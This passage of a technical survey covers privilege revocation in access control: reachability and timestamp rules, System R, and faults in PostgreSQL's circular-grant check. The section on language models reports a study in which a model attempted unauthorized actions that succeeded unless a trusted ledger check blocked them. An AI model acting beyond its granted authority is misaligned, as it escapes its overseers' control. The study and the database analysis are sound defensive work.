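A and B have each issued a denial against X. C is independent of A because of the path through B, and independent of B because of the path through A. Neither denial therefore blocks C's grant, and X has access under the definitions of both Hagström et al. and Aucher et al. Yet every path to X goes through A or B, who have both denied X access. Cramer et al. call this a security threat.

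The remedy is to test independence from a *set* of people, here A and B together. An equivalent rule looks at whole paths. Let $D$ be the set of denials, with $(u, v) \in D$ if $u$ has denied $v$. Then X has access only if there is a grant path $v_0, \ldots, v_n$ from O to X such that

$$(v_i, v_j) \notin D \quad \text{whenever } 0 \le i \le j \le n.$$

In other words, nobody on the path has denied anyone who comes later on it.

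This is much harder to check. In an ordinary search from the owner, the system can mark C once and discard the route that led there. With denials, the route to C determines which steps are allowed after C, so the system may have to store many routes. Cramer and colleagues prove that deciding whether someone has access under this rule is NP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that handles every large case quickly. The earlier, unsafe definitions need only quadratic time.

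The proof turns a logic puzzle into a grant graph. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions such as "$a_1$ is true" or "$a_3$ is false", and a solution assigns truth values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. In the graph, a path from O first passes through a "true" or a "false" principal for each variable, then through one of three principals for each clause, one per condition. Each "true" or "false" principal has denied every principal whose condition contradicts it. A permitted path to the end therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

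Limiting grant paths to length $m$ makes the problem more manageable. With $n$ principals, checking access then takes $O(n^m)$ time, which is polynomial for a fixed $m$ but still grows quickly. Cramer and colleagues also consider a company in which people can receive grants only from their direct boss, though any superior can deny them access. Checking a person's access there takes time quadratic in their depth in the hierarchy. But this restriction rules out the cases that cause the problem, because nobody in that company can have a second grantor.

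### Letting the reason decide

When an employee changes jobs, as in Bertino and colleagues' example, coworkers should keep the access that the employee gave them. Several of these papers contrast this with an employee who has abused a permission, where it makes sense to remove the coworkers' access too.

The reason for a revocation also affects whether a second grantor's permission should survive it. Abassi and Guemara El Fatmi describe an assistant professor who works in several university departments and leaves one. The professor who granted access for that department revokes it, but the assistant may still need the same files for work in the others. A weak revocation is appropriate because the other grants have their own justification. If the assistant had leaked the files, the professor might prefer a strong revocation, but even that would not remove a grant from a department head whose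 authority did not come from the professor.

In *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control* (2017), Ambrossio objects that earlier researchers used such reasons to motivate their revocation rules but defined the rules ad hoc. Ambrossio proposes that the reason for revoking should determine the rule. This proposal draws on *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation* (2015), in which Ambrossio, with Cramer and Van Hertum, developed a logic for expressing how far principals trust one another and why someone grants or revokes a privilege. A set of revocation rules is acceptable if a user gets access whenever the reasons for the grants and revocations justify it. Their refined rules meet this condition, but Hagström and colleagues' original definitions do not.

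Using a logic to judge rules is sensible, but it depends on getting the logic right. Cramer and Casini later acknowledged that the logic was highly complex and that its many design choices left room for doubt about whether it captured people's intuitions. They turned to simpler requirements, such as that a local revocation should affect only its target. One of these, about when the order of two actions should matter, exposed a fault in the 2015 rules that the logic had not revealed.

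The system can't infer the reason for a revocation from the grant graph, so revokers have to state it, and they may exaggerate their distrust to get a stronger revocation. Restricting strong revocations to grantors who depend on the revoker limits the damage.

### Labelled grants

Besides the revoker's complaint about someone with two grantors, Griffiths and Wade raise a related one about the people further down the chain. Suppose A and B both grant X a privilege with the grant option, at times 5 and 10, and X grants it to Y at time 15. The record doesn't show whether X passed on the privilege from A or the one from B.

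This makes no difference while Y is using the privilege, but it matters if A revokes. A may have given X the privilege specifically to pass on to Y, for example because A, X and Y form a chain of management. Y keeps the privilege after A revokes, contrary to what A would expect, because B's grant still supports X's grant to Y. A therefore loses control over Y's access and can't even predict the outcome, since A is not allowed to examine X's other authorizations.

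Their remedy is to let users label grants. When someone revokes a labelled grant to X, the system also revokes all grants that X made with the same label, and continues down the chain. It does this even if X has the privilege from elsewhere, unless X also has a grant with the same label from an independent source. In their example:

| Time | Grantor | Grantee | Grant option | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
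| 5 | A | X | yes | L1 |
| 10 | B | X | yes | none |
| 15 | X | Y | no | L1 |

If A revokes the L1 grant, X keeps all rights on the table through B, but Y loses them. Without labels, Y would keep them.

Griffiths and Wade took the idea from *capabilities*, which are tokens that carry permission to use something. In the capability system they describe, passing on a permission means copying one token, so each copy has exactly one source. The copies form a tree, and a revocation removes the revoker's branch. Labels let database users get a similar result for the grants they choose to label.

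But the labels are optional, and X decides whether to label the grant to Y. If X doesn't, B's grant will still support it. Even if X does, X can use B's authority to grant Y the privilege again after A's revocation. So labels let A keep the privilege from Y only if X cooperates.

### Paths that allow different things

A holder can lose some privileges in a revocation and keep others. In the example with read, insert and update, X kept read and update but lost insert, because no remaining grant included it. Rosenthal and Sciore extend this to grants with conditions attached, such as a time of day or a secure connection.

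A privilege passed through a chain of grants carries the limits of every grant in the chain. In their example, the creator of a table lets Joe insert rows between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and Joe lets Amy insert rows on Mondays. Amy can therefore insert rows only on Mondays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Joe can't give Amy more than he has, even if he leaves the hours out of his grant.

Separate paths, by contrast, widen what a holder may do, because the system accepts a command if any one valid path allows it. For each grant $g$, let $E(g)$ be the set of commands that meet its conditions for using the privilege. If $P(X)$ is the set of valid paths to X, then X may issue the commands in

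$$\bigcup_{p \in P(X)} \ \bigcap_{g \in p} E(g).$$

A revocation removes from $P(X)$ every path that contains the revoked grant. X keeps the union of what the remaining paths allow.

A revocation removes only the access that no other path permits. For example, suppose X can read a table during office hours through a grant from A, and at any hour over a trusted connection through a grant from B. If A revokes its grant, X can no longer read the table over ordinary connections, but can still read it at any hour over a trusted one.

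The system has to check each path as a whole, because a grant can also limit when the recipient may pass the privilege on. Rosenthal and Sciore describe a user x who makes two grants to y. One lets y use the privilege only over a trusted connection but pass it on at any time. The other lets y use it without limits but pass it on only at certain times, which include 10 a.m. but not midnight. At midnight, y grants the privilege to z without adding limits. Only the first of x's grants could have authorized this, so z needs a trusted connection. If y had made the grant at 10 a.m., z could have used the privilege without one.

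If x revokes the grant that requires a trusted connection, y loses nothing, because the other grant allows unlimited use. But z loses the privilege, because the other grant did not allow y to pass it on at midnight. To handle the revocation correctly, the system must record when y made the grant. Other conditions may require more facts, such as whether y was a manager at the time. Rosenthal and Sciore suggest that each organization decide which of these facts to keep, and that people write conditions using only those.

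## Whether the order of grants should decide what survives

In Rosenthal and Sciore's last example, the system had to record when y made a grant because the grants had time conditions. System R uses grant times even without such conditions. After a revocation, it keeps a holder's grant to someone else only if the holder still has the privilege, with the grant option, from an earlier grant.

Griffiths and Wade illustrate this with an employee table. A, B and C each give X some privileges with the grant option, and X passes them on to Y:

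| Time | Grantor | Grantee | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | X | read, insert |
| 20 | B | X | read, delete |
| 25 | X | Y | read, insert, delete |
| 30 | C | X | read, delete |

At time 35, B revokes everything B granted to X. X can still delete rows because of C's grant at time 30, and Y can still read and insert because X has had both privileges from A since time 15. But Y loses the delete privilege, because X gave it to Y at time 25, before C's grant, which is the only delete grant X has left.

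Under the reachability rule, by contrast, Y keeps the delete privilege as long as C has a grant path from the owner that doesn't use B's grant to X. The graph after B's revocation still contains C → X and X → Y, so that path extends to Y.

Now suppose C had made the same grant at time 22 instead of 30. The final graph has the same arrows, but X's remaining delete grant now predates X's grant to Y, so System R lets Y keep the privilege. Unlike the reachability rule, the timestamp rule can therefore give different results for the same graph.

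### How timestamps remove circles

A timestamp can be a real time or a counter value, as long as timestamps always increase and no two GRANT commands share one. When someone revokes a grant to X, System R deletes its record and looks for $m$, the time of the earliest remaining grant to X that carries the grant option. The system then revokes every grant of the privilege that X made before $m$ and repeats the procedure for each recipient. If no such grant to X remains, $m$ is the current time, so the system revokes all of X's grants of the privilege.

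Griffiths and Wade apply this to a circle with one person outside it. With O as the first grantor, and with times added for illustration, the grants are:

- O → X at 5, X → Y at 10, Y → X at 15, X → Z at 20

O revokes the grant to X. X still has the grant from Y, so $m$ is 15. The system deletes X → Y, which is older, and leaves X → Z for now. Y now has no grant, so the system deletes Y → X too. That was X's last remaining grant, so the system then deletes X → Z. The counting rule would have stopped after deleting O's grant, because X still had one from Y.

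The same thing happens to every orphaned cycle. When the system accepts a grant, the grantor is either O or someone who already has the option from an earlier grant. Whenever a holder later loses a grant, the system deletes any of the holder's own grants that no longer have an earlier supporter. So once the procedure ends, take any remaining grant $g_0$. If O didn't make it, it has a remaining supporter $g_1$ from an earlier time. If O didn't make $g_1$ either, that grant has an earlier supporter $g_2$, and so on:

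$$t(g_0) > t(g_1) > t(g_2) > \cdots$$

The times decrease along the chain, so no grant can appear twice. There are finitely many grants, so the chain must end, and it can end only at a grant that O made. The chain read backwards is therefore a grant path from O. No grant in an orphaned cycle has such a path, so none can survive.

This also means the timestamp rule never keeps a grant that the reachability rule would remove. If $\tau$ is the set of grants it keeps, then $\tau \subseteq \mu \subseteq \nu$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the least and greatest fixed points from the earlier comparison of the reachability and counting rules.

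If support must come from an earlier grant, there is only one fixed point. If there were two, some grant would be the earliest to belong to one but not the other. O can't have made that grant, because both sets contain all of O's remaining grants. It must therefore be supported by an earlier grant, which belongs to both sets. But then the grant it supports must also belong to both, which is a contradiction. This is why System R can check one person's grants at a time and never has to search outward from the owner.

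The proof requires a supporting grant to be *strictly* earlier than the grant it supports, and the published procedure doesn't quite ensure this. Suppose O grants B the privilege at time 5 and B grants it to itself at time 7. After O revokes its grant, the earliest grant B still holds is from time $m = 7$. The procedure deletes only grants that B made before $m$, so B's grant to itself survives. Deleting grants made at or before $m$ would fix this. Griffiths and Wade don't say whether System R accepted self-grants. Bertino and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a supporting grant as one with a smaller timestamp than the grant it supports.

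A search from the owner removes the same cycles without using the times of the grants, so their remark that timestamps are necessary to prevent cycles is too strong.

### The case for each answer

The timestamp rule does what "as if never granted" requires. If we replay the delete example without B's grant, X has no delete privilege to pass on at time 25, because C doesn't grant it to X until time 30.

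Bertino and colleagues use similar reasoning for non-cascading revocation, in which the system rewrites dependent grants in the revoker's name. In one of their examples, D grants a privilege to E at time 50 but doesn't receive it from C until time 60. If C later revokes D's privilege without cascading, the system doesn't list C as E's grantor, because D's grant to E can't have been based on C's grant to D.

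The timestamp rule also limits what a new grantor supports. C's grant to X supports only the grants X makes afterwards, whereas under the reachability rule it also supports everything X has already done with the privilege, including grants to people C has never heard of.

Timing still matters under the reachability rule. Suppose B revokes at time 28 instead of 35. X then has no delete privilege, so Y loses it too. C's grant at time 30 gives the privilege back to X but not to Y, because the system has already deleted X's grant to Y. If B waits until 35, Y keeps the privilege, whereas the timestamp rule removes it in both cases.

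A system could avoid this by keeping a grant on record after its grantor loses the privilege and letting it take effect again if the grantor regains the privilege. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of delegated authority among AI agents, analyses this "persistent-edge" policy, among others. Its drawback is that C's grant to X could restore Y's access long after everyone had assumed it was gone.

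The main argument for the reachability rule is that people can understand its results. In the same example from Bertino and colleagues, D receives a privilege from B at time 40, grants it to E at 50, receives it again from C at 60, and grants it to F at 70. B then revokes its grant to D with cascade. E loses the privilege, as does G, who received it from E, but F keeps it. D made both grants and still has the privilege and the grant option. An administrator looking at the graph without its timestamps could not explain why E lost the privilege and F kept it.

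Griffiths and Wade concede part of this, calling it "unattractive but acceptable" that whether one grant survives depends on when another was made, provided the revoker doesn't mind whether the person downstream keeps the privilege.

The removal also achieves little if D is still trusted, because D can immediately grant the privilege to E again. Until D does, E's programs stop working. More generally, anyone who loses access under the timestamp rule but not under the reachability rule could get it back if the people on the remaining path repeated their grants in order.

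Replaying the commands "as if never granted" gives a precise result for the records, but it is also a poor guide to what people would have done. The replay holds every other command fixed, so it assumes that X, having failed to give Y the delete privilege at time 25, would not have tried again after hearing from C, though X probably would have.

For everyday changes of staff and duties, the reachability rule therefore seems the better default. The timestamp rule makes more sense when the revoked grant should never have existed, for instance because an intruder made it from B's account. Then everything X did under that grant is suspect, and a later grant from C doesn't show that anyone has reviewed what X did. The SQL standard doesn't allow this choice, because its privilege descriptors don't include a time.

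### Why repeated grants must stay on record

Under the timestamp rule, the system also has to keep grants that look redundant. If the same grantor gives the same privilege to the same person twice, Griffiths and Wade's method keeps only the earlier timestamp. Ronald Fagin showed in 1978 that dropping the later one can deprive people of privileges they should have.

Four grants are enough to show the problem. Suppose that A and B already have a privilege from O with the grant option, and that all of these grants carry the option too:

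| Time | Grantor | Grantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | X |
| 20 | X | Y |
| 30 | B | X |
| 40 | X | Y |

The 1976 system ignores X's second grant to Y, at time 40, as a duplicate. If A then revokes its grant to X, the earliest grant X still holds dates from time 30, so the system deletes the grant X made to Y at time 20 and Y loses the privilege. In a replay without A's grant, X's first grant to Y fails but the second succeeds, so Y should have kept the privilege.

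Keeping only the later record would cause the opposite problem. If Y had granted the privilege to Z at time 25, that grant would seem to predate Y's own authority, and a later revocation could wrongly remove it. Griffiths and Wade chose the earlier timestamp to prevent this. Fagin's corrected mechanism keeps both records, and he proved that it gives the right result. Bertino and colleagues also allow several grants between the same two people.

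A system can safely discard some duplicate grants. If X grants the privilege to Y at times 20 and 21 and receives no grant in between, any revocation that removes support for the first grant also removes support for the second, so the system doesn't need the second record. Other duplicates are harder to judge, because a record is useless only if no combination of later revocations would make it matter. The number of combinations doubles with every grant, so checking them all is impractical on a large graph. A system can instead discard the obvious duplicates and store the rest.

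The reachability rule needs only one record for each grantor and grantee, plus a note of whether any of the grants carried the option.

### How much history a system needs

Choi and colleagues ask more broadly how much of a long series of grants and revocations an AI agent, or the system that checks its actions, must retain to decide later whether someone may act.

They define the answer by what could happen next. For a history $h$ of grants, revocations and uses, let

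$$\rho(h) = \{\, z : h \text{ followed by } z \text{ is valid} \,\}$$

where a sequence is valid if everyone in it has the authority for each step at the time they take it. Two histories can share the same stored state exactly when $\rho$ is the same for both. Choi and colleagues call this the *residual authorization state*.

A list of current holders doesn't contain enough information to determine who keeps access after a revocation. If O has granted access to A and B, both are on the list whether or not A has also granted access to B. But if O then revokes its grant to B, B keeps access only if A has also granted it.

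Even a complete table of who can reach whom through grants isn't enough. Take a chain from O through $N$ holders, O → $v_1$ → … → $v_N$, and add any number of shortcuts that skip forward along it. The shortcuts don't change who can reach whom, because everyone could already reach everyone further along. But to find out whether a particular shortcut to $v_j$ exists, people can revoke every other grant to $v_j$ and see whether $v_j$ still has access. There are $N(N-1)/2$ possible shortcuts, so at least

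$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different states have the same reachability table. With ten holders, that is about 35 trillion. Storing which one is the case takes only 45 bits, one per shortcut.

Without revocation, one bit per holder is enough for each privilege. With revocation and no limit on the number of grantors, each privilege needs about $N^2$ bits, one for each possible grant, so no exact method can use much less space than storing the whole grant graph. Allowing each holder only one grantor reduces this to the order of $N \log N$ bits, but then no holder can have a backup grantor.

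These figures assume that authority depends only on reachability. Under the timestamp rule, even the grant graph would not be enough to determine which privileges survive a revocation. Suppose X has $k$ grantors and has granted the privilege to Y. X could have made that grant after receiving any number of its own grants from 1 to $k$. All $k$ histories produce the same graph, but they differ in which revocations would remove Y's privilege.

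Choi and colleagues also prove a link between reachability and a more detailed kind of record, which they use in their experiments. In this ledger, every grant by someone other than the owner names one *parent*, the earlier grant that authorized it. If the parent stops being effective, so does the grant. Let $G_k$ be the graph of effective grants of one privilege after $k$ events. Under certain conditions, for every holder $v$ and every $k$,

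$$v \text{ has the privilege in the ledger} \iff \text{there is a path from } O \text{ to } v \text{ in } G_k,$$

and updating the graph with the reachability rule after each event always gives the same $G_k$ as the ledger.

One of the conditions is that if a grant's parent fails, the grantor must not still have the privilege from another source. This excludes the case in dispute here. In the delete example, X still has the privilege from C after B revokes. The ledger would remove Y's privilege because B's grant is recorded as the parent of X's grant to Y, while the reachability rule would keep it. Choi and colleagues point out that the equivalence fails in such cases.

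Naming a parent isn't the same as using timestamps, either. These are the results for Y's delete privilege after B revokes at time 35, if X's grant names B's as its parent:

| C's grant to X | Reachability | Timestamps | Named parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| at time 30 | Y keeps it | Y loses it | Y loses it |
| at time 22 | Y keeps it | Y keeps it | Y loses it |

### Language models as record keepers

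To test whether language models can handle such histories, Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of short scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair have the same current permissions, reachability table, later revocation and final request, but their correct answers are opposite. In one pair, an administrator lets a manager post in a channel, and the manager passes the privilege to an agent. The agent then receives a second grant, from the administrator in the first version and from the manager in the second. After some irrelevant events, the administrator revokes the manager's privilege and the agent asks to post a message. The correct answer is to allow the request in the first version and refuse it in the second.

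A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly. Always refusing therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 25 percent on average. The versions differ in who made the second grant, so these pairs don't test whether a model can apply a timestamp rule.

Four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) first received only an automatic extract of the events, limited to 256 tokens, or word fragments. Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 solved none of 16 pairs, and Mistral Small 4 solved two. When the models also received the correct decision from a trusted source, the first three solved all 16 and Mistral Small 4 solved 15. With placebo decisions, which depended only on the request and the time, none of the four solved any pairs. The models could evidently follow a correct answer, but these results are little evidence of whether they could work one out.

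In a test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history and none when given the extract. The extracts for the two versions of each pair were identical, so even a better model could have solved a pair only by giving different answers to the same input.

Choi and colleagues also prove a limit for partial information. Suppose the history contains $m$ random yes-or-no facts about shortcuts, and the agent retains at most $b$ bits of information about them before learning which one will matter. Its average error rate is then at least

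$$h^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{b}{m}\right) \quad \text{for } 0 \le b \le m,$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ and $h^{-1}$ gives the solution between 0 and ½. An agent that retains half of the information will be wrong at least 11 percent of the time. More reasoning doesn't help unless the agent can consult the history or the ledger again. The limit concerns bits of information, so it can't be read off from a cap on tokens.

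In a harder test, Qwen and Gemma had to keep their own notes. In each of eight steps, the model saw only its previous notes and eight new events, and rewrote the notes within 1,024 tokens. It then learned of a final revocation and a request. The 96 pairs covered earlier histories with direct revocations, cascading revocations and expired grants. For comparison, the models also answered from the full history and from an exact ledger:

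| Information available | Pairs solved by Qwen | Pairs solved by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ledger | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| Full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Model's own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

The exact ledger always fit within the token limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. Qwen often wrote notes that followed the required format but failed tests of what would happen after further revocations, including in 17 of the 32 pairs with direct revocations. Gemma's notes were invalid in every pair with cascading revocations, for example because they kept a grant but left out its parent. For expired grants, Gemma's notes passed the tests in 30 of 32 pairs, but it solved only 15 of those 30.

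Finally, Choi and colleagues compared letting Qwen act on its own decisions with first checking each action against a trusted ledger. In 128 scenarios of each kind, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions, all of which went through unless the check was there to block them. The check didn't improve Qwen's judgment, as Qwen solved no pairs in either condition. They conclude that the record doesn't have to be inside the model, as long as the mechanism that authorizes each action can consult it.

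## Refusing circular grants when they are made

System R and the SQL standard accept circular grants and deal with them when someone revokes a privilege. A system can instead reject any grant that would complete a circle. Without circles, the counting rule gives the same results as the reachability rule, so the system never has to search for paths from the owner during a revocation.

PostgreSQL refuses circular grants when they are made. Its developers' public mailing lists contain the original reasoning for this and several later reports of circular grants that it failed to refuse.

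### PostgreSQL's check

In 2004, PostgreSQL's revocation procedure deleted a holder's grants to others without checking whether the holder still had the privilege from someone else. Tom Lane, one of the developers, noticed a problem with circular grants while adding that check. In *Re: Bogus permissions display in 7.4*, he points out that, with the check in place, the owner could no longer revoke the privilege from two holders who had granted it to each other. A single holder could also prevent revocation by granting the privilege to itself.

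Lane's solution was to test each new grant that carries the grant option. PostgreSQL keeps an access list for each table, with an entry for each pair of grantor and grantee. Unless the grantor is the owner, it takes these steps:

1. Copy the access list.
2. In the copy, revoke every grant to the would-be grantee that carries the option, and cascade.
3. Check whether the would-be grantor still has the option in the copy. If not, reject the grant.

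In the circle of two, the list contains O → B and B → C when C tries to grant the privilege to B. PostgreSQL deletes O → B from the copy, and the cascade deletes B → C. C has no grant left, so the command fails with the message "grant options cannot be granted back to your own grantor". A self-grant also fails, because removing the grantee's grant option removes the grantor's.

PostgreSQL does not check grants made without the grant option for circularity. This is safe because a circle of grants can support itself only if every grant in it carries the option. PostgreSQL also does not let users give the option to PUBLIC, which prevents the disguised self-grants that were possible in System R.

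PostgreSQL's developers (2012) found that the other half of Lane's change, the test for another grant, had failed in every release since 8.0 because the code compared the wrong bits. Until the fix in August 2012, revoking one of a holder's grants removed what the holder had granted to others, even if the holder had a second grantor, so people lost access they should have kept. The error also made circles harmless, because the cascade went all the way round any circle downstream of the revoked grant and deleted every grant in it. PostgreSQL therefore did not depend on the check at grant time until the fix.

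### A circle that passes the check

Lane reasons that if the grantor still has the option in step 3, the grantor did not get it directly or indirectly from the grantee. But the test shows only that the grantor has at least one source that doesn't depend on the grantee. The grantor may also have a source that does, and may later lose the independent one.

Suppose O grants a privilege to both B and C with the grant option, and B and C then grant it to each other, also with the option:

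| New grant | Deleted from the copy | Grantor's remaining source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → C | O → C | O → B | accepted |
| C → B | O → B, then B → C | O → C | accepted |

O now revokes the grant to B. B still has the option from C, so the procedure stops after deleting one entry. O then revokes the grant to C, who still has the option from B, and the procedure stops again. The access list now contains B → C and C → B, an orphaned cycle that the check is meant to prevent.

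By default, PostgreSQL rejects a revoke if other grants depend on it, but it checks for dependent grants only if the holder has lost the grant option. Here neither B nor C ever loses it, so both commands succeed without CASCADE and O gets no warning.

This derivation uses the rules as Lane states them, and PostgreSQL's source code follows the same steps. Running four GRANT commands and two REVOKE commands on a test database would confirm the result. In *REVOKE's CASCADE protection doesn't work with INHERITed table owners*, Champion (2026) had already doubted whether the check prevents cycles in general, but neither he nor the developer who replied had looked into it.

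O doesn't even have to grant the privilege to two people. Suppose O grants it only to A, who grants it to B and C, who then grant it to each other:

- O → A, A → B, A → C, B → C, C → B

PostgreSQL allows each of the last two grants because its grantor also has the grant option from A. When O revokes A's privilege with CASCADE, PostgreSQL deletes O → A, A → B and A → C. But B and C still have grants from each other, so both keep access even though O has revoked the only grant it made.

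Once such a circle exists, later checks can also give the wrong result. Suppose B grants the privilege back to A before O revokes anything. PostgreSQL removes A's grant option in the copy, and with it A's grants to B and C. B still appears to have an independent source, C, although both got the privilege from A, so PostgreSQL accepts B → A. When O now revokes A's privilege, A still has the grant from B, so the command succeeds even without CASCADE and nobody loses anything.

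This is because step 2 uses PostgreSQL's ordinary revocation procedure, which follows the counting rule. That rule is reliable only on a graph without circles, so the check depends on the condition it is supposed to maintain.

**Restoring a backup.** Mutual grants can cause trouble even when everyone's access is legitimate. Go back to the example in which O granted the privilege to B and C, and suppose that O revokes only B's grant. The remaining grants are:

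- O → C, C → B, B → C

B and C still have a grant path from O. But PostgreSQL restores a database by running its GRANT commands again, and no order lets all three of these commands succeed. B can't grant anything before receiving the option from C. Once B has it, the check rejects B → C, because taking the option away from C would also take it away from B. The restored database would give both people the correct access, but the restore would report an error.

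An owner who finds an orphaned cycle may not be able to remove it. Konstantin Knizhnik, who started the 2026 discussion *Mystery with REVOKE PRIVILEGE*, suggested that revoking all of a role's privileges on a table should remove them no matter who granted them. Lane replied that the SQL standard clearly limits a revocation to grants made by the person revoking or by the grantor named in the command.

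A superuser, an administrator who bypasses permission checks, can act as C and revoke the grant to B with CASCADE, which removes both grants in the circle. *Allow choosing specific grantors via GRANT/REVOKE ... GRANTED BY* (Bossart and Lane, March 2026) makes this easier by letting a user name the grantor whose grant the command should remove, provided the user inherits that grantor's privileges. An ordinary owner who isn't a member of B or C still can't do this.

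### Role membership as a hidden path

The circles above consist entirely of entries in an access list. PostgreSQL users can also get the grant option through role membership, which the table's access list doesn't show. A role that is a member of another role can inherit that role's privileges, including its grant options. Members of the role that owns a table inherit the owner's right to grant anything on it. Each membership is therefore an extra arrow in the grant graph.

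Singla (*Revoke role membership does not remove cascade privileges*, 2025) discovered the problem when a database upgrade failed. Say O owns a database and has granted B all privileges on it with the grant option. If B tries to grant them to itself, PostgreSQL correctly rejects the command. But if O first makes B a member of the role O, the same command succeeds. The check removes B's own grants from the copy, but B still has the grant option as a member of O. PostgreSQL then records B as the grantor, because B also holds the option directly.

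If O later ends the membership, B's self-grant stays on the list. The upgrade failed because it had to run that grant again, and without the membership B no longer passed the check. Singla also noticed a security problem. Even after O revokes B's right to grant the privileges, B can still grant them to others, because the self-grant is now an orphaned cycle with one member.

Singla's instructions for ending the membership name the two roles in the wrong order, so they wouldn't end it. But Reshke (2026), in *check_circularity does not prevent from creating circular grants*, reproduced the restore failure with the correct command and showed that B doesn't need to belong to the owner role. In that version, O grants a privilege with the option to B and to another role, R, which B belongs to. B can make a self-grant because it inherits the option from R. If B leaves R, the self-grant remains,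 and restoring the database causes an error.

Champion found a related fault in revocation. A role called `admins` owned a table and had a member, `bob`. It granted `bob` all privileges on the table with the grant option, and `bob` then granted them to himself without it. When Champion tried to revoke the first grant, PostgreSQL should have refused because `bob`'s self-grant depended on it. It did refuse on a second table whose owner role didn't include `bob`. On the table owned by `admins`, it revoked the first grant and left the self-grant in place, because `bob` still counted as having the grant option through his membership in `admins`.

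### The proposed repairs

All these faults have the same cause. The check and the revocation procedure both test whether someone has the grant option by calling `aclmask`, which counts inherited options as well as direct ones. PostgreSQL has another function, `aclmask_direct`, that counts only direct ones.

Champion proposed using `aclmask_direct` in the revocation procedure and applying the change to older releases. The reviewers agreed with the change. It makes the test for a remaining option consistent with how PostgreSQL names grantors, because PostgreSQL attributes a grant only to the owner or to a role that holds the option directly.

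The check at grant time has been harder to repair. Reshke first suggested that step 2 should also strip the option from every role whose privileges the grantee inherits. Borodin (2026) objected that this would reject legitimate grants. Suppose B is a member of role A, the owner grants the option to A, and A grants it to B. A's option comes from the owner, and the grant to B would remain valid if B left A. Reshke's change would still remove A's option from the copy and reject the grant as circular. Borodin suggested using `aclmask_direct` in step 3 instead, and Reshke's second version does this.

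Tiwari (2026), reviewing Champion's patch, had already tried the same change and found another objection. Some databases contain a self-grant made by someone who is still a member of the owner role. These databases can be backed up and restored today because the membership lets the self-grant pass the check again, but the restore would fail under the stricter check. Champion had questioned whether a stricter check would break any backup that works now, and Tiwari gave a complete example of one. Tiwari concluded that PostgreSQL must change how it writes or restores backups before it can tighten the check.

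The command that ends a membership could also check for grants that relied on it. But memberships apply to a whole PostgreSQL server, while each database on the server has its own access lists, so the command would have to inspect databases other than the one the user is connected to. Reshke considered having PostgreSQL refuse to end the membership in such cases but thought it better to reject the self-grant when it is made.

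Reshke tested the two patches in August 2026 and found that neither fixes the fault that the other addresses, so PostgreSQL needs both. PostgreSQL's development version contains neither patch, since it calls `aclmask` in both places. Even applying both patches wouldn't prevent the mutual-grant circle, because B and C hold all their options directly and both functions return the same results for them.

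### Loops of membership and loops of grantors

A system might forbid two kinds of loop, which even PostgreSQL's developers have confused. In a *membership loop*, role A is a member of role B and B is a member of A. In a *grantor loop*, A gives B the right to grant something, and B gives that right back to A. A grantor loop can exist even if neither role is a member of the other.

The ISO/IEC standard SQL:1999 forbids membership loops in its rules for granting roles, which state that "no cycles of role grants are allowed". Neither those rules nor the rules for granting ordinary privileges ban grantor loops. Such a ban is unnecessary because the standard's revocation rule removes any circle of grants that no longer traces back to the owner.

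PostgreSQL roles can also be granted, so role grants can form grantor loops too. The counterpart of the grant option is the *admin option*, which lets a member of a role add other members. Release 16 extended the circularity check to this option. While reviewing the patch in 2022, Stephen Frost mistook the new check for the standard's ban on role cycles. He also wondered whether the grant it rejects, from B back to A, would have any effect, since A must already have the admin option to give it to B. Johnston (2022), in *Re: pg_auth_members.grantor is bunk*, explained that having the admin option twice can be useful. If A gave the option to B, A can't get it from B, but can get it from P, who received it separately. A could then lose either grant and keep the option.

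Roles have no owner, so PostgreSQL treats grants by the bootstrap superuser, the first administrator account on a server, as if an owner had made them. To test a new grant, it checks whether the grantor would still have the admin option if all the would-be member's existing grants of the role were removed. It locks the role during this check. Otherwise, two users could each grant half of a circle at the same time, and both grants would pass because neither would be on record when the other was checked.

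According to a comment in the code, the check is meant to keep the chains of grants acyclic, so that a cascading revocation can always remove everything that depends on the revoked grant. But role revocation also uses the counting rule, so mutual grants get through in the same way. If the bootstrap superuser gives two users the admin option, they give it to each other, and the superuser then revokes both original grants, each user keeps the option through the other.

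An orphaned cycle of role grants could do more damage than one on a table, because two users could use it to stop an administrator from making a complete backup. PostgreSQL's tool for backing up a whole server, `pg_dumpall`, has to write role grants in an order in which each grantor already has the admin option. The version committed with the new check makes repeated passes over the grants, each time writing those whose grantors already have the option. It could never write either grant in an orphaned cycle, so it would exit with an error.

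### Complaints about release 16

The new rules for roles soon affected administrators who had no circular grants. In *Superuser can't revoke role granted by non-superuser*, Kukushkin describes a superuser who tries to remove a member from a role and gets only a warning, because someone else granted the membership. The superuser has to name that grantor in the command. Kukushkin argues that superusers should be able to revoke privileges they didn't grant.

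*Re: pg_dumpall can't be restored with different bootstrap superuser* (2026) raises another complaint, about moving a backup to a new server. The backup names the old bootstrap superuser as the grantor of some memberships. If the new server has a different bootstrap superuser, PostgreSQL rejects those grants because the old account is an ordinary superuser there, with no recorded admin option. Lane replied that a superuser should surely count as having the admin option on every role.

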